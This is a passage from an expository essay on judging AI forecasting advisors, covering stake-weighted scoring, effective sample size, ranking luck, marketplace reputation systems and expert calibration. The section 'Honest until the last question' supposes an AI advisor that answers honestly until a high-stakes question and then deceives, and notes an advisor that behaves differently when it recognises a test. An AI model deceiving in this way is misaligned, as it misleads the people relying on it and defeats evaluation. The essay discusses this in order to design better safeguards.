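Proper scores differ only in their weights, but the choice of score can still affect training. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one model on five different scores. The copies trained on the Brier score and the logarithmic score each did best on the score they were trained on, though by small margins. The copy trained on a score that put most of its weight on thresholds near 50 percent did worst on both measures and was the worst calibrated. Only about 28 percent of the events happened, so many of the forecasts that needed improving were probably outside the range this score emphasized. A score that emphasizes a narrow range of thresholds may therefore be a poor way to train an advisor, though it may be a good way to choose among finished ones.

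A larger reversal appears when the question is about a quantity. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compared language models on yes-or-no questions and on corresponding questions that asked for a range of possible values. More capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions (a correlation of 0.45 across 27 models) but worse on long-range forecasts of quantities (−0.42). The second correlation is based on the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for whether the quantity will exceed each possible level.

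The more capable models came out ahead again (0.50 across 28 models) when the researchers turned the same forecasts of quantities into yes-or-no forecasts about a single level, so the format of the questions was not the cause. Their errors were concentrated among unusually high values, which a question about one level can miss. The level is part of the question and is separate from the probability at which a user acts, but the danger is similar. A city planning hospital beds could choose the advisor that best predicts whether an epidemic will pass 1,000 cases, and find that it is the worst at judging the chance of 50,000.

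The problem arises repeatedly when an AI agent carries out a task in many steps. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) ask the agent at every step how likely it is to succeed in the end. They score each answer with a proper scoring rule and add up the scores using weights fixed in advance. Their standard weights favour early steps, when there is still time to intervene. In a ten-step task, the first step gets 18 percent of the total weight and the last gets 2 percent. They can also choose a scoring rule that emphasizes low or high thresholds.

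Developers more often check only whether an agent is more confident in runs that succeed than in runs that fail. Raghu and colleagues found that recalibrating an agent's probabilities could substantially change its proper score while barely changing such ranking measures. Suppose an agent estimates a 60 percent chance of success in cases where it succeeds 30 percent of the time, and its user takes over whenever the estimate is below 50 percent. The agent may rank its runs perfectly, but the user will not take over in these cases, even though the agent usually fails them.

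### When people check the advice

So far the user has only compared the forecast with a threshold. Many users look for more information before deciding, and advice can change what they look for. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, show mathematically that when this happens, accurate advice about a low-stakes category can make decisions worse.

In their example, a worker sorts cases into three serious categories and a routine one. A correct answer is worth 30 points for a serious case and 5 for a routine one. Each case has a 12.7 percent chance of belonging to each serious category and a 62 percent chance of being routine. The worker can investigate further, but this takes effort. Without AI, the worker concentrates on telling the serious categories apart and never answers "routine". The resulting decisions are worth 4.594 points on average.

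An AI advisor then gives honest information about whether a case is routine, but none about which serious category it might belong to. The chance that the case is routine rises to 70 percent four times in five and falls to 30 percent otherwise. When it rises, "routine" becomes a reasonable answer, and the worker puts less effort into distinguishing the serious categories. The average value of the decisions falls to 4.567.

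That is a loss of only 0.6 percent, but another of their examples shows a loss of 17.6 percent. In that example, the AI identifies every severe case, and a doctor who would otherwise have tested the remaining patients stops doing so. Some of those patients then miss treatment that would have helped them. In both examples the decision-maker is better off overall, because the effort saved matters more to them than the loss in quality. The patients, who don't share in the saving, are worse off.

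Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when there are only two possible states of the world, as with a yes-or-no question. Under their standard measure of effort, it also cannot happen in sorting tasks that have equal stakes for all categories or only three categories. Their model assumes people know how reliable the advice is and respond to it rationally, and they did not test the model on real workers. They recommend that anyone auditing an AI advisor measure its accuracy separately for each category and record which tests and searches people carry out after receiving its advice.

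## How unequal weights shrink the evidence

A stake-weighted score can depend on only a few questions, even if it is proper and everyone accepts its weights. The more unequal the weights are, the fewer questions determine the average and the more luck affects it.

### Effective sample size

If scores on different questions are independent and all have the same variance σ², the variance of their stake-weighted average is σ²Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². A plain average of n questions has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted independent questions that would carry as much evidence as the weighted record:

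n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

Suppose a record has 990 minor questions with a weight of 1 each and ten major questions with a weight of 1,000 each. The weights add up to 10,990 and their squares to 10,000,990, so the effective sample size is 10,990²/10,000,990, or about 12. This measure comes from survey statistics, where some respondents stand for more people than others. *weightflow* (Ferreira, 2026), a paper on survey software, expresses the same loss as a design effect, the real sample size divided by the effective one, which is about 83 in this example.

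The effective sample size is 12 rather than 10 because the minor questions hold 9 percent of the weight, and with 990 of them, their average varies very little. This adds no evidence about the major questions, of which there are still only 10.

More extreme weights leave even less evidence. With the weights worked out earlier, a record of one heater recall and 999 phone chargers is worth barely more than one question. Weights that are closer together lose almost no evidence. The 150 building-safety questions that He weighted 3, 2 and 1 are still worth 143, but those weights also hardly changed the result.

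The formula fails if the scores on heavy questions vary more or less than the others. *balance* (2023), another paper on survey software, notes that the formula assumes no correlation between weights and outcomes. Rare disasters can hide this variation. If each of the ten major questions is about a disaster with a 2 percent chance of happening, and the advisor says 2 percent every time, there is an 82 percent chance that none of the disasters happens. All ten scores are then 0.0004, so the record shows no variation, even though a single disaster would have produced a score of 0.96.

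### What twelve questions can detect

*Foresight Arena* calculates how many forecasts are needed to show that an advisor beats a prediction market. The advisor's edge is the market's average Brier score minus the advisor's. On a question with a true probability q, a market price b and a forecast p, the variance of the edge is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². If the advisor copies the market price, its edge and the variance are both zero, so the forecast provides no evidence of its skill, however heavily the question is weighted.

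The calculation assumes independent questions, true probabilities of 50 percent and forecasts that differ from the market by 15 percentage points. For a one-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting a real edge), the number of questions needed is

n ≈ 0.139 / edge².

That comes to about 350 resolved yes-or-no questions for an edge of 0.02 and 14 for an edge of 0.10. These figures are calculated, not measured on real advisors.

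The figure of 14 is probably too low. An advisor that states the true probability and differs from the market by 15 points has an edge of 0.15², or 0.0225. For an edge of 0.10, it would have to differ by about 32 points, which makes the results noisier, and the same formula then gives 62 questions. For an edge of 0.02, the corrected number is about 310, so the larger figure needs much less correction.

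Even on the original assumptions, 1,000 equally weighted questions could detect an edge of 0.012, while the record worth 12 questions could detect only edges of at least 0.107. Detecting an edge of 0.02 with the same mix of weights would take about 29,000 questions, 290 of them major. Real edges may well be smaller than 0.02. The paper's simulation included three agents that drew on the true probabilities rather than the market price. After 350 forecasts, their edges were 0.003 to 0.005, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

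### Questions with a common cause

So far the ten major questions have been independent, but consequential questions often share a cause. One financial crisis can decide whether several banks fail and whether a government defaults. If a group has m questions and any two scores within it have a correlation of ρ, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this formula to safety tests whose prompts come from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29 percent of the number of prompts.

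If the ten major questions have a correlation ρ of 0.5, they count as 10/5.5, or 1.8, independent questions, and the whole record of 1,000 counts as 2.2. Adding more questions about the same crisis hardly helps, because the group can never count as more than 1/ρ, which is two here.

Paleka and colleagues give an example in which a hidden coin decides whether every later coin flip has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. Before the hidden coin lands, an honest forecaster gives every flip a 50 percent chance of heads. One gambler always says two-thirds, and another always says one-third. The honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Each gambler expects 0.222 if the hidden coin matches their guess and 0.333 if it doesn't, which is worse on average. But with enough flips, one of the gamblers will almost certainly finish ahead of the honest forecaster, because even a thousand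 flips test only one guess about the hidden coin. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecast dates as well as new questions, so that an event such as the 2024 American election affects only one period.

Another response is to give related questions less weight. Metaculus proposed this in 2024 for its AI tournaments, using the example of 15 questions about which countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox. In a group of N logically related questions, each gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three related questions then count as 1.5 questions in total, and 15 count as 3.75.

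This makes sense for measuring skill, but in a stake-weighted score it would remove real stakes, since an epidemic in 15 countries does more harm than an epidemic in one. It seems better to leave the consequence weights alone and widen the margin of error. Evaluators also can't use the Metaculus significance test unchanged, because it takes the sum of the weights as the sample size. That is reasonable when an independent question has a weight of 1 and related ones have less. With consequence weights, the test would use a sample size of 10,990 for the record worth 12 questions.

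Evaluators can estimate the margin from the scores. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that takes every pair of questions in the same group, multiplies their deviations from the average score, and adds the products to the usual variance. If an advisor tends to get related questions wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the margin grows. For a stake-weighted score, evaluators would also need to multiply each deviation by its question's weight. But the method needs many groups. If every question belongs to the same crisis, the deviations cancel and the formula gives a margin close to zero, even though the real uncertainty is greatest in that case.

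### A correction for dependent calibration questions

In Cooke's method, human experts state ranges for unknown quantities. They are scored on calibration questions, whose answers the examiner already knows, and the score reflects how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to do at least as badly by chance. The usual calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If one shock pushes many of the answers the same way, a well-calibrated expert can miss many ranges at once and look incompetent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) develops a correction for this dependence. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68 percent of calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5 percent.

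The correction uses each question's attributes, such as the kind of quantity, the region and the period. It assumes that two questions are less correlated the more attributes they differ in, and estimates the strength of the correlation from the experts' results. The estimated correlations give a design effect. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective number of questions, which replaces the actual number in the score.

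In studies of three topics, 21 questions on political violence were worth about 11 independent ones, 18 on terrorism were worth about 13, and 20 on oil and economic growth were worth about 11. These estimates are fairly rough, mainly because a single set of outcomes isn't enough to fully separate a shock that surprised everyone from an expert's own bias. Under other plausible assumptions, the political violence questions were worth anywhere from 8 to 15.

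If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of questions provides no more evidence under Cooke's method than about 15 independent ones. This limit is higher than the limit of four for an average score because Cooke's method records only which range each answer falls in, which hides some of the correlation.

Correcting for dependence also makes bad experts harder to detect. With 30 independent questions, the score detected an expert whose estimates were off by half a standard deviation 54 percent of the time. With 30 strongly related questions and a correction based on the true correlations, it did so only 26 percent of the time. The rate is lower because related questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Calleo studied human experts, but the same problem would arise when testing an AI advisor on related questions.

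### Luck at the top of a ranking

When Metaculus applied its weights to the 2024 tournament, one bot rose from 13th place to 6th, partly because its three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as only 1.5 forecasts. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus took such changes as a sign of how much noise remained.

Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated how often the best forecaster wins. In a 100-question tournament between two people, one typically off by 10 percentage points and the other by 15, the better forecaster wins about three times in four. With 300 contestants whose typical errors range from zero to 30 points, the winner is most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the very best never win.

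This happens because the best forecasters give nearly identical answers and get nearly identical scores. Less accurate forecasters scatter around the true probabilities, and a few happen to err toward what actually occurs. The paradox disappears when even the best contestants are off by 15 points, though the winner is still less likely to be among the very best than one might expect. The model also assumes that contestants make independent errors, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong together.

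Unequal weights make such luck more likely. Aldous considers questions with true probabilities of 50 percent. One forecaster always says 50 percent, and another says 40 or 60 percent at random. Over 100 questions, the second has about a 15 percent chance of winning. Over 1,000 equally weighted questions, the chance is below 0.1 percent. In the record with ten major questions, it is 38 percent, because the second forecaster wins by guessing the right side on at least six of them.

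Rankings also overstate the winner's score, because coming first takes luck as well as ability. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect, known as the winner's curse, by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from a benchmark and re-ranking the AI models each time. In a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with scores for 173 models on 500 software tasks, two models shared the lead with 79.2 percent. Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was 0.9 percentage points too high, and that 13 models belonged in a leading group whose order could not be determined from the test. Seven of the 13 new records set on the benchmark in 2025 beat the previous record by less than 0.9 points.

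The overstatement is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. By that rule, an overstatement of 0.9 points on 500 equally weighted tasks would grow to almost 6 points on a weighted record that provides only as much evidence as 12 equally weighted tasks, and more advisors would score too close together to tell apart.

Rankings of AI forecasters are already uncertain without consequence weights. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. The top ten bots' average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, a gap smaller than the average width of their confidence intervals, which was about 8.5 points.

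### Capping, compressing or separating the weights

An evaluator can recover some precision by making the weights less unequal. Capping sets every weight above a limit equal to that limit. Compressing replaces each weight w with a value such as √w or 1 + log₁₀ w, which keeps the weights in the same order but narrows the differences between them. The score stays proper if the evaluator chooses the method in advance.

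In this example, an advisor has an average Brier score of 0.05 on the 990 minor questions and 0.30 on the ten major ones. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 0.2 for the score on each question.

| Weight of each major question | Effective sample size | Margin of error (95%) | Share of weight on major questions | Advisor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (unchanged) | 12 | ±0.11 | 91% | 0.277 |
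| 100 (capped) | 39 | ±0.06 | 50% | 0.176 |
| 32 (square root) | 155 | ±0.03 | 24% | 0.111 |
| 10 (capped) | 597 | ±0.02 | 9% | 0.073 |
| 4 (logarithm) | 923 | ±0.01 | 4% | 0.060 |
| 1 (equal weights) | 1,000 | ±0.01 | 1% | 0.053 |

Logarithmic weights recover nearly all the precision of equal weights, but only by making the score almost a plain average again. A rival that scores 0.10 on every question is a much better choice when most of the harm comes from the major questions. It ranks ahead under the first three sets of weights and behind under the last three.

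The narrower margins therefore apply to a different quantity. This problem is well known in research that uses weights to correct comparisons between groups of patients. *Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies* (2023) points out that dropping people with extreme weights implicitly changes what a study estimates. *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights* (2022) adds that the bias from dropping or capping can remain however large the sample gets. Capping thus makes the most sense for small records, and *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison* (2022) likewise predicts that capping will help less as samples grow.

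Ferreira's software can choose the cap automatically by minimizing an estimate of the squared bias plus the variance. But the bias depends on how much worse the advisor does on major questions, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. In the example, the best cap is about 350 if the advisor's score is really 0.15 worse on those questions, and about 55 if it is 0.05 worse. Ten questions can measure the difference only to within about 0.12 either way, so they are little help in choosing between the two caps.

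Doubt about the weights is a better reason to cap them. If raters can't agree whether a question deserves a weight of 100 or 1,000, capping it at 100 may lose little real information, and it prevents one rater's guess from dominating the record.

Reporting each stakes band separately avoids changing the weights. The advisor's results would then be 0.05, give or take 0.01, on minor questions and 0.30, give or take 0.12, on major ones. The result on major questions is no more precise than before, but readers can see that it rests on ten questions, and the good record on minor questions can't hide the poor record on major ones. Readers have to decide for themselves how to combine the two results. If an evaluator needs a single ranking, the least misleading option is probably to leave the weights unchanged and print the effective sample size beside each score. In this example that size would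 be 12, or about 2 if the major questions all concerned the same crisis.

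## Requiring a record on comparable questions

Separate results for each stakes band show how little evidence there is about major questions, but they leave readers to decide what to do about it. Under the stakes-matching rule, a user relies on the advisor for a new question only if its record on comparable questions is good enough, and otherwise does what they would have done without it.

### The procedure, step by step

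Suppose a government wants to know whether a forest contains a valuable medicinal plant. It can wait a year for a survey, or it can ask an AI advisor now and act on the answer. If the plant is not there, waiting costs $8 million in lost farm income.

It first classifies the question by its consequence weight. With the survey available, that weight is $46.4 million, which falls in the $1 million to $100 million band. It then retrieves every resolved question in that band from the advisor's record.

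The next step is to check that there are enough comparable questions. The number needed depends on how accurate the advisor has to be. There is an 80 percent chance that the plant is not there, so waiting costs $6.4 million on average compared with knowing the truth. If the advisor is wrong at a rate e, whatever the truth is, following it costs e × $46.4 million. That is better than waiting only if e is below 6.4/46.4, or 13.8 percent, so the advisor has to be right more than 86.2 percent of the time. Even a record without mistakes needs 21 questions to establish this with 95 percent confidence. If the government finds fewer than 21, it should wait for the survey.

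If there are enough, it computes a lower bound on the advisor's success rate. For an advisor that was right on k of n questions, the lower bound L is the rate at which a result at least this good would happen only 5 percent of the time:

Σ C(n, j) Lʲ(1 − L)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions from n. The government relies on the advisor if L is at least 86.2 percent.

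Suppose the advisor's record has 1,000 questions, and it was right on 941 of the 960 weighted at $500,000 each and 34 of the 40 weighted at $10 million each. Its stake-weighted accuracy is 92.1 percent, with a lower bound of about 88 percent, so it passes. But only the 40 heavier questions are in the right band. Its accuracy on those is 85 percent, with a lower bound of about 73 percent, so it fails.

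The weighted average is misleading because the 960 lighter questions still hold 55 percent of the total weight. Using that average, the government would expect to lose $3.7 million by following the advisor, much less than by waiting. Using the matched questions, it would expect to lose $7 million, slightly more than by waiting.

The rule is strict, since an advisor has to get at least 39 of 40 matched questions right to pass. An advisor with a true accuracy of 95 percent would pass only 40 percent of the time, so the government would often reject an advisor it would have been better off following. Such a rejection is easier to accept if the government can run a survey instead than if it has to guess.

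### Cheap goods first, expensive goods later

Online marketplaces faced the same problem long before AI advisors did. A seller could earn good ratings on cheap goods and then cheat on expensive ones. Researchers call this the value imbalance problem. *ReputationPro* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) mentions an Australian on eBay who took more than AU$10,000 this way and a Californian who took more than US$300,000.

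In one example, a seller has delivered 198 phone SIM cards at $1 each and cheated two buyers who each paid $700 for an iPhone. With 198 good ratings out of 200, the seller's score is 0.99. If ratings were weighted by price, the score would be 198/1,598, or about 0.12, which would deter other iPhone buyers.

Weighting the score by stakes doesn't help the first iPhone buyer, because before that sale the seller's score is perfect with or without weights. A record limited to sales of around $700 would be empty, which would warn the buyer that the seller has no history at that price.

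*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) simulated how profitable such cheating is. The simulated market had 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers who cheated at random and 250 who followed a cheating strategy. Buyers learned whether a seller had cheated them only after 14 days. The table shows a strategic cheater's profit under five reputation systems, as a percentage of an honest seller's.

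| Reputation system | Honest on small sales, cheating on large ones | Honest for 45 days, then cheating for 15 | Always cheating, under a series of new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 146% | 139% | 5,573% |
| Beta | 126% | 59% | 229% |
| TRAVOS | 225% | 74% | 310% |
| Yu and Singh | 200% | 270% | 263% |
| Basic Trunits | 35% | 101% | 292% |

Exploiting value imbalance was more profitable than honesty under every system except Basic Trunits, which Kerr and Cohen had designed earlier. To make a sale, a Basic Trunits seller needs trust units in proportion to the sale's value, and the market operator holds those units until the buyer reports back. The seller's balance grows if the sale was honest, and the seller forfeits the units if it was not. But Basic Trunits did not stop the other two strategies, partly because it gave every new account some starting units.

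### Making large sales count for more

Other systems also scale each rating by the value of the sale. Gaur and Sharma (2011), in *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market*, give each seller a reputation r between 0 and 1. For a sale of value x, let

η = 1 − 1.01^(−x/1000).

An honest sale raises the reputation r by η(1 − r), and a dishonest one lowers it by 2η(1 − r). Cheating on a sale worth 100 lowers a reputation of 0.37 to 0.369, while cheating on one worth 20,000 lowers it to 0.14.

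Each honest sale of value x multiplies the shortfall, 1 − r, by 1.01^(−x/1000), so only the total value of honest sales matters. If we ignore a discount for repeat customers and the opinions of other buyers, the seller could repair the damage from cheating on 20,000 with about 31,000 worth of honest sales. This could be one large sale or 310 sales worth 100 each. Value weighting therefore means a seller needs a higher total value of honest sales to build a reputation, but can still build one without ever making an expensive sale honestly.

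A different formula can weaken even this protection. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (Gaur, Sharma and Bedi, 2013) describes a seller who makes five honest sales at 700 and then cheats on one at 2,000. The cheating lowers the seller's reputation by more than an honest small sale raises it. But under the paper's formula, the change in reputation grows slowly with the value of the sale. A sale worth 100 changes the seller's reputation by 52 percent of its current level, and one worth 2,500 changes it by 92 percent. Seven honest sales at 100 would more than make up for cheating on one at 2,500.

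Value weights also do little against sellers who switch between honesty and cheating. Schlosser, Voss and Brückner (2006), in *On the Simulation of Global Reputation Systems*, tested agents that earn a good reputation, cheat until it is ruined, and then start again. Neither sums nor averages of ratings protected against these agents, with or without value weights.

Systems dominated by the latest ratings did protect against these agents, even when the agents made up 80 percent of the market. In the version that Schlosser and colleagues propose, the latest rating has a weight of 1, the one before it 1/4, then 1/9, and so on. However long the seller's history, the earlier ratings together weigh less than 0.65, so a single bad rating turns the score negative.

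A score that reacts this quickly depends on very little evidence. By the formula for effective sample size, a record with these weights is equivalent to at most 2.5 equally weighted ratings. That may be enough to spot a seller who has stopped delivering, but not to tell whether an advisor is right 85 or 95 percent of the time.

### Ratings for the sale about to happen

The alternative is to compute a new rating for each sale. Wang and Lim (2008), in *The evaluation of situational transaction trust in e-service environments*, had already proposed tying a seller's past ratings to the next transaction. ReputationPro gives the buyer three averages: one for past sales of the same product, one for a wider category of products within a price range and period, and one for everything the seller sold within a price range and period.

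A buyer considering a $1,600 Canon camera could look at the seller's ratings over the past six months for Canon cameras of the same type priced between $1,000 and $2,000. If there are too few ratings, the buyer can widen the category to all cameras of that type, then to all digital cameras. Because the new item's price is near the middle of the range, this avoids the problem that fixed stakes bands have near their boundaries.

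Computing a rating for every buyer takes more work than publishing one number, and the experiments in the ReputationPro paper measure the time this takes. Using data modelled on the sales of two eBay sellers, Zhang and colleagues cut the average time to answer a query by 12 to 67 percent compared with three earlier methods. They did not measure how much fraud the ratings prevented, but they cite their own earlier study, in which contextual ratings revealed risks in a coming sale better than single-number ratings did.

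Letting buyers choose the comparison also lets someone who already wants the camera keep changing the category, price range and period until the seller looks good. If each test is run at the 5 percent level, an advisor just short of the required standard has close to a 5 percent chance of passing it by luck. With ten independent tests, the chance of passing at least one is about 40 percent. Overlapping comparisons would lower this figure, but it is still safest to choose the conditions before looking at the results.

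### What has to match besides the size of the loss

An advisor that is good at $10 million questions about shipping may know little about plants. Schlosser and colleagues similarly note that a person's reputation for expertise in computer science is no evidence that they are a trustworthy customer. After several frauds, the business marketplace Alibaba told buyers to check whether a supplier usually sold the category of product it was offering.

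Time horizon also matters, because forecasting a river's level next week takes different skills from forecasting it in 2040. Short-horizon questions resolve first, so a new advisor's record consists almost entirely of them.

Reversibility is harder to handle because it affects which answers can be checked and recorded. If the advisor says the plant is not there and the government clears the forest, nobody may ever find out whether the advisor was wrong. If it says the plant is there, the forest remains and someone can check. A record on irreversible decisions can therefore omit the most damaging mistakes and make an advisor look better than it is. The remedy is to count unresolved questions too, and to be suspicious if most of them followed the same kind of answer.

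The last condition is what the advisor, or the company behind it, could gain by misleading the user. In a marketplace, the price measures both what the buyer could lose and what the seller could take, so larger sales are more tempting, as Zhang and colleagues note. With advice, the two amounts can differ widely. A wrong answer about the forest could cost the public $200 million and bring the developer nothing, unless it has an interest in the land. If the question is which $50 headphones to buy, a wrong answer does little harm, but a developer that earns commissions could profit from it millions of times. A good record on questions where lying would have gained nothing is therefore weak evidence about a question where lying would be profitable.

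Each condition makes the comparison fairer but shortens the record. The numbers below continue the forest example and are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Condition added | Questions left |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Consequence weight between $1 million and $100 million | 40 |
| About plants, wildlife or land use | 18 |
| Answer took at least a year to arrive | 7 |
| At least one of the two errors was irreversible | 3 |
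| Developer could have gained from a wrong answer | 0 |

The procedure needs at least 21 questions, and requiring the subject to match already leaves fewer than that. With the same mix of questions, the advisor would need a record of about 7,000 questions for 21 of them to meet every condition except the last.

An evaluator should therefore add a condition only if they have reason to think that performance depends on it. The record is seldom enough to show whether it does. If 18 of the 40 questions are about land and 22 are not, a difference in success rates can be distinguished from chance only if it is larger than about 22 percentage points. The evaluator usually has to rely on what people know about the subject and about how the developer trained the advisor.

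### Similarity weights instead of strict bands

A less strict approach keeps every question but gives less weight to those less like the new one. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier reputation models that did this by estimating trust in a new situation as a weighted sum of trust in known situations.

For example, an evaluator could start with the 40 questions in the right stakes band and halve a question's weight for each further condition it fails. Suppose that 3 of them match on subject, horizon and reversibility, 4 fail one of these conditions, 11 fail two and 22 fail all three. The weights are then 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the effective sample size is

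(3 + 4/2 + 11/4 + 22/8)² / (3 + 4/4 + 11/16 + 22/64) = 10.5²/5.03 ≈ 22.

Strict matching would leave three questions, while similarity weights leave the equivalent of 22, just above the minimum of 21.

However, the evaluator made up the rate at which the weights fall. If each mismatch cut the weight to a tenth instead of a half, the same record would be worth only 4 questions, and if mismatches made no difference, it would be worth 40. A larger effective sample size also reduces only the influence of luck on the result, and doesn't make shipping questions informative about plants. Schlosser and colleagues concede that it is unclear when and how reputation carries over from one context to another.

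Similarity weights are most useful when evaluators can test the assumption behind them. An evaluator could hide the results for some land-use questions, predict them from the rest of the record using several sets of weights, and see which set predicts best. But this requires a fair number of resolved questions, which a top stakes band seldom has. In that case, it may be more honest to report the strict result beside the weighted one, so that users can see how much a pass depends on questions unlike their own.

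### From sellers to AI advisors

AI could make contextual records much cheaper to compile. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a browser tool that would collect the past statements of public figures and organizations, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and have a language model score each one. It could then show when someone is reliable on one topic but regularly overpromises on another. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. It also argues that a general reputation is easier to game than a topic-specific one.

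People could protect their topic-specific scores by saying only dull, safe things or by deleting statements that turned out to be wrong. Forethought suggests also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes them. The tool is meant for public statements, but AI advisors give most of their answers in private conversations, so a matched record for an AI advisor would depend on users or developers sharing those answers. A developer could leave out the embarrassing ones.

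An eBay rating is evidence about one seller, but every copy of the same version of an AI advisor is the same trained model, so one copy's answer is evidence about the others. If 1,000 hospitals each ask one very consequential question a year, none of them will ever have a useful record alone, but a shared record would cover 1,000 questions after one year.

Pooling the copies' records works only if the copies are similar in practice. A copy with a medical database and careful instructions may perform quite differently from one without them. Copies also share flaws, so a thousand of them can all give the same bad advice at once, whereas a thousand independent sellers are unlikely to all start cheating at the same time. The pooled record will not reveal a shared flaw unless some of its questions happen to involve it.

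Version changes are a bigger obstacle. They are most like a marketplace account changing owners but keeping its ratings. Suppose an advisor answers 40 matched questions over two years, but its developer releases a new version every three months. Each version then answers only five. If the evaluator halves the weight of older answers with each new version, the effective sample size for the latest one is about 15, still short of 21.

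Newer versions are usually better, as the rapid gains of the bots in the Metaculus tournaments suggest, so an old record may understate how good a new version is. But a version that is better on average may still be worse in some stakes bands. Providers could keep an older version available for consequential questions until its successor has built up a record. Users would give up some improvement but know more about the version they are using. Asking the new version all the old questions is quicker, but it may have learned the answers in training.

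Some matched questions may also be tests, with nothing really at stake. An advisor that recognizes a test has nothing to gain by answering dishonestly, whereas a seller who ships a $700 phone gives up a real chance to steal $700. Such a test doesn't match on the last condition in the table, however large the loss described in the question.

Matching has one advantage over most of the systems that Kerr and Cohen tested. In those systems, cheats could profit by opening new accounts because buyers preferred unknown sellers to disreputable ones. Matching excludes both unknown and disreputable advisors, so a developer gains nothing by relaunching a discredited advisor under a new name. But it also excludes honest newcomers, who need a record to get consequential questions and can only build that record by answering them.

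### Honest until the last question

No record can rule out an advisor that is honest on every question but the last. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an advisor is dishonest, and that a dishonest advisor behaves exactly like an honest one except that it misleads its user the first time more than $40 million is at stake. After 1,000 good answers to questions with lower stakes, the chance is still 1 percent, because both kinds of advisor would have produced the same record. Weighting the answers differently doesn't change this. Matching the stakes would help if the record included questions above $40 million, because a dishonest advisor would already have been caught misleading its user on the first of them. But no earlier question could expose an advisor that waits for its final question or its single most profitable one.

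Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models people who build credibility by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and describes when they would profit from such a betrayal. Roughly, they profit when the gain from one deception exceeds everything their reputation would earn in future. If a developer expects another $20 million in profit from honest advice, a $10 million bribe is not worth taking but a $30 million bribe is. If the developer is about to shut down, almost any bribe is worth taking.

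Both marketplace designs have this weakness. Kerr and Cohen note that planned exits are extremely hard to combat and affect most reputation systems, including their own. Gaur and Sharma argue that a seller won't throw away a reputation that took many large sales to earn, but they make an exception for transactions of very high value, where a user most needs protection.

Some evidence of this comes from eBay. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average. This is consistent with some sellers cheating before they leave, though a failing business might also deliver late and then close.

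Slow feedback makes a last deception worse because it can be repeated before anyone notices. *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies* (Sirur and Muller, 2022) found that exploiting the delay before a reputation catches up is an effective exit strategy. A seller whose reputation lags by 14 days can cheat for two weeks before it suffers. An AI advisor whose answers take a year to check could mislead users in thousands of conversations before the first wrong answer was discovered.

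Users can still limit the damage by raising the stakes gradually, for instance by letting an advisor answer questions twice as consequential after every 21 good answers. An advisor starting with questions worth $1,000 would need 336 good answers to qualify for the forest question. If users check each answer before asking the next question, the first betrayal would involve at most about twice the stakes of questions the advisor had already answered honestly. This method also lets new advisors work their way up to high-stakes questions, but it relies on skill at one level carrying over to the next.

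Another way to deter deception is to require the developer to put down a deposit larger than anything it could gain from a wrong answer. Unlike a reputation, the deposit does not lose value as the end of the arrangement approaches. But it only works if someone can prove the deception afterwards, and the developer's loss would not deter an AI system whose aims differ from the developer's.

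## Whether test questions must resemble the real ones

Matching a track record on subject, stakes and several other conditions at once usually leaves too few questions, so it matters how closely a test question has to resemble the real one. People who consult human experts have long faced this problem, because they turn to experts for answers nobody can look up and so can only test them on other questions.

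In 1988 Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed what became the classical model of expert judgment. In this model, experts who do well on calibration questions get more weight when an analyst combines everyone's answers to the real questions, called the questions of interest.

### How the classical model scores experts

Questions usually ask for a quantity, and an expert answers with three numbers. The expert should believe that the true value has a 5 percent chance of being below the lowest number, a 50 percent chance of being below the middle one and a 95 percent chance of being below the highest. The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After M calibration questions, the analyst finds the share sₖ of true values that fell in each interval and calculates

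r = 2M Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

This is zero if the shares equal the probabilities and grows as they differ more. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an r at least this large. Analysts calculate it using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is a rough approximation when there are only ten questions.

The best possible score with ten questions is 0.83, which an expert gets when one true value falls below the range, one above it and four in each middle interval. If three fall below, three above and two in each middle interval, the score is about 0.002.

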